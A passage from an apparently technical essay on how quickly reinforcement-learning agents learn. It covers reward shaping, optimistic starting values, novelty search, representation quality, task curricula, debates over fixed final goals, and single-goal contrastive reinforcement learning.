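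The step penalty fits this scheme too. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, the reward at the exit is 9, and the potential is 10 everywhere except at the exit, where it is 0. An ordinary step then gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the final step gives 9 + 0 − 10 = −1. An agent that receives −1 per step and starts with a table of zeros therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only reward is 9 at the exit and whose table starts at 10. No route is worth more than 9, so the table that starts at 10 overestimates every action, and the agent explores until experience has corrected it. This explains why *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) can offer a change of reward and a change of starting values as alternative remedies.

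The action gap may not explain the speed-up on the 60-state chain. At a discount rate of 0.95, the step penalty is equivalent to a goal reward 19 times as large plus optimistic starting values. Multiplying every reward by 19 doesn't change which entry becomes the highest in a table that starts at zero, so the larger gap alone makes no difference to an agent that compares entries. The speed-up must come from the starting values. A larger gap could still help a neural network, whose estimation errors might hide a difference of 0.0024.

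For an agent that learns values in a table, shaping is equivalent to choosing the starting values, since the designer could have written the same numbers into the table beforehand. Those numbers need not contain any knowledge of the maze. A potential of 10 in every cell contains none, yet it still makes the agent explore systematically. At the other extreme, the designer could set the potential to the true value of each cell. Every step along a shortest route would then earn 0 and every step away from it an immediate loss, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. But to set this potential, the designer must already know how far every cell is from the exit, which is most of the solution.

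Wiewiora suggests that shaping might offer more than starting values do when the potential depends on properties of the state that are missing from the agent's own representation. For example, a designer who can measure a robot's position could reward the robot for progress that it can't recognise from its camera. The reward would then partly make up for a poor representation during training.

A badly chosen potential slows learning. Wiewiora notes that the agent may need exponential time to find the goal if the starting values are too low. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Tiered Reward* when testing their own reward scheme, which sorts states into tiers from worst to best and gives every tier below the top a negative reward. Each negative reward is more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as the reward of the tier above, which is more than ten times as large at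 a discount rate of 0.9. They proved that the resulting policy is never dominated, meaning that no other policy can reach the goal sooner or avoid obstacles longer without doing worse on the other measure.

Zhou and colleagues tested an agent that had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, and it learned fastest with the tiered reward. They also used the same tier values as a potential for shaping. When its value table started at zero, the shaped agent did orders of magnitude worse than an agent with a plain step penalty. Because the potentials are negative, $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ is positive when the agent stays within a tier, so actions it had already tried looked better than untried ones. When the table started at 100,000 instead, the shaped agent explored properly but still learned more slowly than the agent with the tiered reward.

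Zhou and colleagues also tested agents that learned from images with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The tiered reward produced the fastest learning in all three environments. In two of these, they had assigned tiers by distance to the goal, so the reward indicated roughly how close the agent was to it. More tiers generally helped, but in a four-room maze, using more than five slowed learning. They think this was because rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 0 left the better tiers almost indistinguishable.

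### How much a rough guess is worth

Designers rarely know the true value of every state, but they often have a rough estimate. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how much such an estimate can speed up learning. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action and adds a bonus to the rarely tried ones. Without an estimate, the agent must visit every state at least once in the worst case. They give it an estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the value of each state and a factor $\beta$ such that the true value is never more than $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

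The agent uses the guess to shrink the exploration bonuses where the guess is low and to cap its own estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose the agent is in a state with a true value of 0.8, and one of its actions leads to a region where the cap is 0.5. After a few tries, the estimate for that action falls below 0.8 and the agent stops choosing it. The agent also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions, which can include an entire section of a maze.

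The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over $T$ episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its main term is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the largest guess and $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the guess can't rule out. There is also a cost for discovering which actions to rule out, which grows only logarithmically with $T$. Without a guess, all the states count and $H^2$ replaces $H\beta\tilde V^{\max}$. If the guess eliminates half the states, the main term implies that the agent needs half as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall. The savings can be larger still if the guess also replaces a large $H$ with a smaller number.

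Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of giving an agent a guess at the optimal values in small mazes whose only reward was 1 at the goal. In one maze, the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal to the left and many irrelevant states to the right. The guess let it ignore the right-hand side and learn much faster. In a corridor with only one direction to explore, the speedup was much smaller. Most of the improvement came from capping the agent's value estimates, and less from adjusting the bonuses. The researchers made the guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. The experiments therefore show how much inaccuracy the method tolerates, but a designer who hasn't solved the maze may not be able to produce a guess this good.

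*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) is a thesis on rewards that speed up learning. In two of its three approaches, an expert who already has the optimal policy and its values designs the reward, and in one of these the expert adjusts it as the agent improves. In the third, the agent designs its own reward as it learns, without an expert, using intrinsic rewards and exploration bonuses.

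A better representation also helps by reducing the number of states. In the lower bound from the first section, an encoder that ignores ten irrelevant details divides that number by 1,024. The encoder does this by merging different pictures of the same place, whereas a good guess about the reward reduces the number of states by letting the agent rule out places that aren't worth searching. An agent could benefit from both, but how much the guess adds depends on how many distinct places remain after the merging.

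### Robots and different learning algorithms

Most of the large gains above come from grids and corridors with a sparse reward. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled joints that had to run at a commanded speed. The basic reward already scored the robot's speed and turning at every step, and penalised falls and wasted effort. The researchers added three terms, for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. They gave these either as direct rewards or in the potential-based form, and ran each version ten times.

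With all versions of the reward, the robot reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, or about 98 million steps (11 days of simulated running). Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster than the others. This would make sense if shaping helps mainly by leading an agent to its first success, because a robot with a graded speed reward gets useful feedback from the start. Without shaping, the robot learned an odd gait with its legs turned inwards and often fell during fast turns. The shaping terms therefore improved the final behaviour more than the speed of learning.

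Potential-based rewards made the designer's job easier. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, results with potential-based shaping changed little. With direct rewards, a large weight made the robot pursue the shaping term at the expense of running. However, training was unstable with the proper discount rate in the shaping formula, so the researchers set it to 1 there and gave up the theoretical guarantee.

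A reward that works well for one learner may also fail for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the task, and repeated the training with different settings.

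Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between the rankings at discount rates of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings at two learning rates. The learning-rate result is more informative because changing the learning rate alters only how the agent learns, while changing the discount rate can change which policy a reward makes optimal.

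Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, DDQN kept the agent fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps, while A2C did so for 107. Sowerby and colleagues had reported that preliminary results with a second algorithm supported their principles of reward design. Booth and colleagues suggest that fast learning may instead depend on the combination of reward, algorithm and algorithm settings.

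Experts had trouble designing a reward for this small task. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped it. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task when food and water were at opposite corners. Participants often rated each condition in isolation and forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

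Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm. Their test was fairly lenient, since it counted anyone who had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Even so, overfitting is a risk in any experiment that compares learning methods. If researchers tune a reward for an agent with a new encoder, for example, and then remove the encoder, performance may drop simply because the reward no longer suits the agent. To credit the encoder with the difference, they would need to repeat the comparison with rewards not tuned for either version.

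## Is a fixed goal an inefficient route to capability?

Every reward in the previous section stayed the same throughout training. Some researchers think this is a mistake, and that agents would become capable sooner without a fixed goal. They use "fixed goal" in three separate claims. The first is that agents learn more slowly when the training process always scores them by the same objective. The second is that they learn more slowly when they always practise on the same set of tasks. The tasks can change while the objective stays the same. AlphaZero, for instance, always trained to win, but it played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The third is that a finished agent with an unchanging final goal of its own learns more slowly than one whose goals can change. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to the others.

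### Deceptive objectives

An objective can describe the goal correctly and still lead a search away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls such an objective deceptive and compares it to a Chinese finger trap. A score based on the distance between your fingers would reward pulling them apart, which looks like progress but doesn't free them. To escape, you first have to push them together, which would lower the score.

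They tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary algorithm named NEAT improved the networks. NEAT starts with very simple networks, copies the highest scorers with small random changes, and now and then adds a neuron or a connection. In one version of the experiment, a robot's score was its fitness, a constant minus its straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. In the other, which they call novelty search, the score depended on how far the robot's final position $x$ was from the final positions of other robots:

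$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier positions that were unusual at the time. A robot scores low if it stops in a crowded corner and high if it stops somewhere new. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran NEAT with random scores.

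In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the goal, so the search has to build on robots that finish farther from the goal before it finds one that reaches it. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with fitness | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
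| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty was also faster in the medium maze, where it needed about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 for fitness. The random column shows how a sparse reward would have done. A reward for reaching the goal gives every robot the same score until one succeeds, so until then NEAT would have been choosing parents at random. In the hard maze, the dense reward did no better than a sparse one would have, and novelty did better than both.

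This is strong evidence against one particular objective, straight-line distance, which ignores walls. If the researchers had measured distance along the corridors, no dead end would have scored well, although they would have needed a map of the maze to do it. Novelty search also has a fixed objective, in the sense that the formula for $\rho$ never changes. The places that score highly do change, because the score depends on where earlier robots have stopped. So the experiment compares two ways of specifying a reward, and it shows that a plausible measure of progress can be worse than none. It does not vary whether the objective stays fixed.

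The result also depended on how the researchers described behaviour. When they described each robot by its fitness (how close it ended to the goal) instead of its final position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The search algorithm was the same, but the new description treated robots in distant parts of the maze as identical, which hid useful intermediate steps. A coarse description that grouped nearby positions into just 16 squares did much less damage. The search still succeeded, though it took about three times as many robots. Novelty search therefore relies on a good representation of behaviour, which the researchers supplied in this case.

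The usual objection to novelty search is that a large space offers endless new things to do, most of them useless. The maze with missing walls supports this, since robots could earn novelty by wandering off outside in slightly different directions, although fitness-based search did no better there. Suppose the agent in the maze with ten lamps could also switch them on and off. If the description of behaviour includes the lamps, each of the 100 cells offers 1,024 "new" outcomes, and an agent could spend most of its time flicking switches. However, novelty search can still work in a large space. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest that NEAT helps because it tries simple networks first, and these tend not to produce chaotic paths. The search seems to fail when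 novelty is easy to get without learning anything about the task.

In a harder test, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, and those from fitness-based search covered 2.88. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with fitness-based search, which often settled on gaits in which the robot lunged forward and fell. Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to find rough solutions that an ordinary objective could then refine, but they do not conclude that it is generally the better method.

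The companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, goes further and argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its gradient helps in reaching it. This is plausible when the objective measures resemblance to the final result, because early steps towards a great invention rarely look like the invention. But AlphaZero achieved an ambitious objective, beating the best chess programs, with a score for winning. It trained against opponents about as strong as itself, so it always had a realistic chance of winning. This avoided the problem by changing the tasks rather than the objective.

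### Does a fixed objective spoil the representation?

In the medium maze, the successful networks found by novelty search had about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for those found by fitness search. The larger networks presumably solved the maze in a more roundabout way, so an objective might affect what a network learns internally even where it doesn't prevent success.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, such as separate circuits for the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if unrelated features interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. The ideal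 is a "unified factored representation", in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network produced each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and NEAT generated the next 15. Visitors followed whatever interested them, and one line of descent ended in a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layers, gave it random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull pixel by pixel.

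The copy looks the same as the original, but its internal activity is very different. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, one can draw any neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, whereas in the copy symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the original can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the copy it just distorts the image.

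A simple function shows why this could affect learning speed. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use $y = |x|$, which a network can represent in a unified way with one slope $k$ or in a fractured way with two slopes, $a$ and $b$:

$$k\left[\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$$

Suppose the slope changes from 1 to 0.25 and the network is trained on new examples only for positive $x$. In the unified network, training corrects $k$, which makes the output right on both sides. In the fractured network, the term with $b$ is 0 for every example, so $b$ gets no gradient and the network needs a second set of examples from the left. But if the new function is lopsided, the unified network gets the left side wrong and the fractured one does better. Which representation is better depends on the next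 task, as it did with the maze and its key.

Lehman and Stanley ran a version of this test by training networks only on positive $x$, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measuring how well each network still fit the left side. A hand-built symmetrical network forgot far less than networks trained by gradient descent, provided the slope changed in small steps. The advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry. They found the same pattern with Picbreeder networks, which did well when the target was a skull opening its mouth but not when it was a skull with an X painted on one side. These experiments measure forgetting, though, and an agent can retain old knowledge without learning new tasks any faster. In the formula above, training on the right doesn't change $b$, so the fractured network would not forget the left side at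 all, and the forgetting must come from entanglement.

It is less clear that the fixed objective caused the disorder. The skull comparison changed several things at once. Picbreeder used human judges and grew its networks from small ones by random variation, while the copy was a full-sized network trained by gradient descent to reduce pixel error. People also tend to like symmetry, so their choices may have introduced it. The test pictures all came from Picbreeder, so a tidy network was certain to exist for each of them, which may not be true of an arbitrary task.

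Kumar and colleagues acknowledge much of this and say they are not recommending Picbreeder's method over gradient descent. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as explicit targets, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. The comparison keeps the algorithm the same, but it both adds a target and removes the human judges. For speed, a fixed target works well with the right algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that evolution aimed at a known Picbreeder image fails, while gradient descent on a network with predefined wiring succeeds.

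*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that kept the fixed target. One experiment preserved the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset the weights of its connections to random values and trained it by gradient descent on the same picture. Many of the resulting neurons were symmetrical, although the network was still less orderly than the original. Another experiment started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular.

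To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. At least 5% of the weights in their networks passed this test on each of three pictures, while none passed in networks of the same size from three standard pruning methods. The measure is crude, because a weight that does almost nothing also passes. But the experiment suggests that the wiring accounts for part of the difference that Kumar and colleagues saw.

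In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, added a self-supervised loss. A second, smaller network learns to compress and reconstruct the activity of the main network's neurons, while the main network learns both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct. The smaller network trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't simply learn to reconstruct disordered activity. With this loss, a network trained by gradient descent to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neuron activity.

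They then measured learning speed on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Without the added loss, a network trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. The added loss cut the number of steps by a factor of about 12 in the median comparison over eight runs.

This experiment is the best evidence in the debate that a tidier representation speeds up learning, and the task objective was the same in both conditions. It weakens the case that good representations require open-ended search, as Sheppard and colleagues themselves point out. However, the network trained repeatedly on the same examples, so although it needed fewer training steps, the experiment does not show that it would need fewer examples. The second network also adds computation to each step. The experiment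 did not involve an agent that has to collect its own data.

Evidence from large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had two separate circuits for counting. GPT-4 answered correctly with every kind of object, but its answers alone don't show whether it had unified the circuits or just seen more examples.

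### Practising on a fixed set of tasks

The corridor from the previous section shows how much the choice of tasks can matter when the objective stays the same. When the only reward was behind the last of the 20 doors, the agent needed about two million steps on average to get through once. Now suppose an episode can begin at any door and ends when the agent pulls a wrong lever.

If a teacher starts the agent at the last door, then at the second last, and so on, the agent has only one unfamiliar door to deal with at a time. It pulls the wrong lever there once on average, then finds the right one, whose entry in the table rises at once because the next door already has a positive value. With $n$ doors left, this takes $n + 1$ steps, so the whole corridor takes

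$$\sum_{n=1}^{20}(n+1) = 230$$

steps on average. The reward and the learning rule are the same as before.

A fixed set of tasks can also do well if it is varied enough. If each episode starts at a random door, the agent begins at the next door it needs to learn in one episode out of 20. It pulls the right lever half the time, so on average it learns a door within 40 episodes and masters the corridor within 800 episodes, or 8,400 steps. Most of the saving therefore comes from including some easier tasks, and adjusting the tasks to the agent reduces the remaining steps by a factor of up to 36.

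By the earlier bit count, a pass/fail reward carries the most information when the agent succeeds about half the time, and none when it always fails or always passes. As the agent improves, each task goes from impossible to trivial, so a fixed set eventually runs out of useful tasks. Adjusting the tasks to the agent's ability helps more when there are more possible tasks, because a smaller share of them will suit the agent at any one time.

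DeepMind tested this on a large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The researchers built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, the other players and the goals, such as standing near a yellow sphere or keeping an opponent away from it. The agent reads its current goal and gets a reward while that goal holds. The researchers found that a fixed distribution of tasks was not enough, so the program tested each candidate task on the current agent and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard. They also trained several agents in parallel, copied the better ones, and had each generation learn partly from the previous one.

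The last generation practised on 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps. It scored on nearly every test task that a person could do, including unfamiliar versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. After half an hour of further training, it also learned some new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all. This is fast if only the further training is counted, but extremely slow if all the earlier training is included. The further training also ran on many machines in parallel, so it involved far more than half an hour of play. Since the system combined adjusted tasks with selection among agents and learning between generations, its final results don't measure how much the adjusted tasks contributed.

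Researchers have since used language models to invent tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle if its attempts to solve it all fail or all succeed. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, which favours puzzles that are hard but possible. The rewards for writing and solving are both fixed formulas, so the training objective stays the same, as it did for AlphaZero, while the tasks keep changing.

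A puzzle about an obscure string operation may be the right difficulty and still teach the model nothing it will ever need. Earle and colleagues looked at what happens without any rule for choosing tasks. They rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of human visitors and told the models to follow their own preferences. The results were less varied and less striking than the human ones. People got from a face to a car in big jumps, by way of an eye and a frog, while the models moved in smaller steps from a car seat to a dashboard to a hood ornament.

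On one measure of visual variety, the AI models' collection scored 0.614 in the standard set-up, compared with 0.612 for a random baseline. Giving the models a thousand different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but also let more nondescript, noisy images spread. So removing the objective did not produce open-ended discovery, and Picbreeder's success probably owed much to its visitors' taste.

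The claim about tasks is the best supported of the three, but it has conditions. The tasks must share skills, as the doors do, or practice on one will not help with another. Choosing tasks that suit the agent requires trial runs, which count as interaction. A varied set is not always necessary, since some agents that learn by comparing the states they have visited can master a hard task from a single distant goal.

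### Agents whose final goal never changes

The objective of a training process need not become a goal of the agent. The robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes steered by their sensors, and the score affected only which of them NEAT copied, so robots selected for novelty did not have novelty as a goal. The maze results therefore cannot show whether a finished agent with a fixed final goal learns more slowly.

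The debate starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form says only that such agents can exist. The strong form says that having a particular goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to build, beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an alien offers people a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip they make. They would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, even though they had never cared about paperclips.

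In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes a related assumption, that an AI would have a "wrapper", a final goal that directs all its abilities and that they cannot alter. Each ability serves a subgoal, such as inferring what people are thinking or finding simple explanations. Nostalgebraist points out that these abilities, rather than the wrapper, would explain why the AI does anything well, and asks why anyone should expect the wrapper to exist. One reply to the post proposes that real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and shifts with experience.

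These arguments are about what kind of agent training is likely to produce. They would bear on learning speed only if the wrapper blocked something that helps an agent learn, and it isn't obvious that it does. An agent whose only final goal is to leave the maze can adopt the subgoal of finding a key, drop it once it has the key, and spend a day mapping corridors if that looks worthwhile. If everything that makes the agent competent happens at the level of subgoals, a fixed final goal doesn't prevent any of it from changing.

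Jessica Taylor's objection in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) is more relevant here because it involves the agent's representation. Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She argues that goals and intelligence are related, but that intelligence doesn't fully determine goals. One reason they are related is that an agent has to state its goal in the concepts it has, and learning changes those concepts.

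Suppose an agent in the maze has the goal of seeing the exit with all ten lamps off. It then acquires a better encoder that ignores the lamps. The new encoder represents all 1,024 views of the exit identically, so the goal no longer picks out one of them. The agent could keep the old encoder running just to check its goal, which takes extra computation. Or it could adopt the goal of being at the exit, which is easier to learn about but slightly different from its original goal.

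A defender of fixed goals can answer that the agent is only redescribing the same goal if the old concept has a clear counterpart among the new ones, just as a driver who switches from street names to map coordinates is still going to the same house. If there is no clear counterpart, the agent must either keep an outdated concept or make a choice that its original goal does not settle. Taylor's argument therefore shows that a fixed goal can be a disadvantage. It would slow learning noticeably only if translating the goal took a lot of work or happened often, and neither is true in the maze.

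Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) argues that enough training should push an agent towards a fixed goal. He reasons that training rewards an agent for doing well in many different situations, and that habits learned in old situations will fail in new ones. An agent does better if it can work out new habits when it needs them, and it needs a stable target to judge them against. If he is right, a fixed goal helps an agent adapt faster, contrary to the claim that it slows learning. But his argument assumes that training is varied and long enough, and that the stable target lies in the agent's final goal. A person solving unfamiliar problems at work also needs a stable target for each one, yet their ambitions may still change over the years.

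A more general reply is that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to learn. Bostrom counts improving one's own thinking among the aims that agents with very different goals would share. For an agent that has to leave the maze $n$ more times, suppose that exploring costs $c$ steps and has a probability $p$ of revealing a route that is $d$ steps shorter. Exploring pays on average if

$$n\,p\,d > c$$

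Suppose exploring takes 100 steps and has a one-in-four chance of finding a route that saves 18 steps per run. With 50 runs left, the expected saving is 225 steps, so exploring is worthwhile. With 20 runs left, the expected saving is only 90 steps, so the agent should stick to the route it knows. An agent that valued exploration for its own sake would explore in both cases. It would lose 10 steps on average in the second case, but it would have a better map if its task then changed.

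The agent also has to know $p$, which deceptive objectives make hard to estimate. If useful discoveries rarely look useful beforehand, an agent will tend to guess too low and explore too little. A capable agent could learn this about itself, or read it in Lehman and Stanley, and set aside time to look for novelty as a means to its fixed end. A beginner with random weights cannot do this, because it has no estimate of $p$ or $d$ and no way to plan. The argument that any goal gives a reason to learn thus applies to agents that are already competent, and it does not explain how they became competent.

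These are all arguments from principle, but an experiment could test them. Researchers could take two copies of a trained agent with the same encoder and stored experience, let only one revise its final goal as it learns, and count how many steps each needs to master a series of new tasks. They would have to give both copies the same reward on each task. Otherwise the copy with the flexible goal might look faster only because it had chosen an easier goal.

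## Can an agent learn quickly from one goal and no reward signal?

Random exploration made the corridor with 20 doors almost impossible to learn. The remedies so far have been a better reward, a map or a set of easier tasks. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave an agent one description of a finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin, and the agent learned the task without any reward, map, demonstration or easier goal.

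Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box or push a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to get through a spiral maze.

### How contrastive reinforcement learning works

The method comes from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The agent uses two encoders to learn which situations tend to follow from which actions. One turns the current state and an action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, which has 64 numbers in the robot experiments. The other turns a possible future state into a vector $\psi(s_f)$ of the same length.

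Training uses stored episodes. The program picks a random step and then a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and these two form a positive pair. The delay between them is random, and at a discount rate of 0.99 each extra step of delay is 1% less likely than the one before. The program collects 256 such pairs and shuffles the future states among them to make negative pairs, which mostly join an action to a state from some other episode. It then adjusts both encoders so that positive pairs have a larger dot product than negative ones. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both are long and point the same way. For a positive pair with future state $s^+$ among $N$ candidates, training maximises

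$$\log\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_j)}}$$

which is the log of the probability of picking the true future out of the $N$ candidates. A second term keeps the sum in the denominator from drifting. Without it, the encoders could raise every dot product for one action by the same amount at no cost, and the agent would then prefer that action for no reason.

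Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, after ideal training, the dot product measures how much an action raises the chance of reaching a state. Up to a constant,

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_f) = \log\frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}$$

where $p(s_f \mid s,a)$ is the probability of $s_f$ among the futures that follow the action, with distant futures counting less, and $p(s_f)$ is its probability among all futures. Suppose one cell of a maze makes up 1% of all sampled futures, 8% of those after a left turn at some junction and 2% of those after a right turn. The dot products are then $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, so an agent that wants to reach the cell should turn left.

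A third network, the policy, takes the current state and a goal and outputs an action. Training adjusts it to maximize the dot product with the goal's vector, with a small bonus for varied actions. The training goals are states from stored experience, so the policy is trained to reach many states the agent has already visited. But when the agent collects new experience, Liu and colleagues always give it the same distant goal. This is their only change to the earlier method, in which a person supplied a range of goals.

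Basic Q-learning passes value back one step per success, but contrastive learning can link a state to much earlier actions after a single visit. It also learns from failed episodes, since each one shows how to reach every state the agent passed through.

### One distant goal against easier goals and dense rewards

Liu and colleagues first measured how hard the tasks were by letting an agent act at random, and it never succeeded. The table compares this random agent with the single-goal agent, averaged over five runs. The last column assumes the single-goal agent's trials were as long as the random agent's.

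| Task | Random steps without a success | Trials before first success | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 75 million | 3,197 | 0.4 million |
| Block in bin | 75 million | 9,329 | 1.2 million |
| Peg in hole | 75 million | 15,895 | 2.0 million |
| Spiral maze | 40 million | 11,724 | 1.2 million |

This is fast only compared with random play. Two million steps is twenty times what the Atari 100k benchmark allows for learning a whole game, and reliable success took even longer.

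Before it had ever succeeded, the robot learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. Some of its behaviour had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Once it succeeded regularly, it visited fewer new positions. The robot also found different solutions in separate runs. In one, it flicked the block against the wall and into the other bin, and in another, it lifted the block and dropped it gently.

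Liu and colleagues compared this agent with one that practised on goals chosen by a person, ranging from easy to hard. The single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate on all four tasks. This is consistent with the corridor example, where easier starting points saved almost all the steps, because the policy here still trains on many goals when it practises reaching states from its stored experience. Only the destination during data collection stays fixed. An agent that pursues easy goals spends part of its time in places it already knows how to reach. When Liu and colleagues replaced the distant goal in the spiral maze with a nearby one, the two methods learned at about the same speed.

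In a separate test, training the policy only on the final goal, while still collecting data with that goal, made it worse at the block task. The agent therefore benefits from learning to reach other goals, even though only the final goal counts toward its score.

The comparison with reward-based methods is harder to interpret. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns values from rewards, rarely reached the goal with a sparse reward, even with hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. SAC also rarely succeeded with a dense reward, although the reward it collected rose during training. A method that generates subgoals halfway to the goal made progress only in the spiral.

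This does not show that dense rewards are useless for these tasks, since earlier researchers had solved the robot tasks with them. In the spiral, the dense reward was based on distance to the goal, which may well be deceptive there. The comparison also changes both the reward and the learning algorithm, and Booth and colleagues found that a reward's success depends heavily on the algorithm that uses it.

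### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues expected their method to fail, because before the first success the agent's estimates for the goal are meaningless and nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration. One experiment suggested that the representation was responsible for the method's success. They replaced the two encoders with a single network that takes the state, action and goal and returns one number. With this network, collecting data for a single goal worked less well than using a range of goals. They ran this test on only two tasks and with smaller batches, because the single network needed too much memory.

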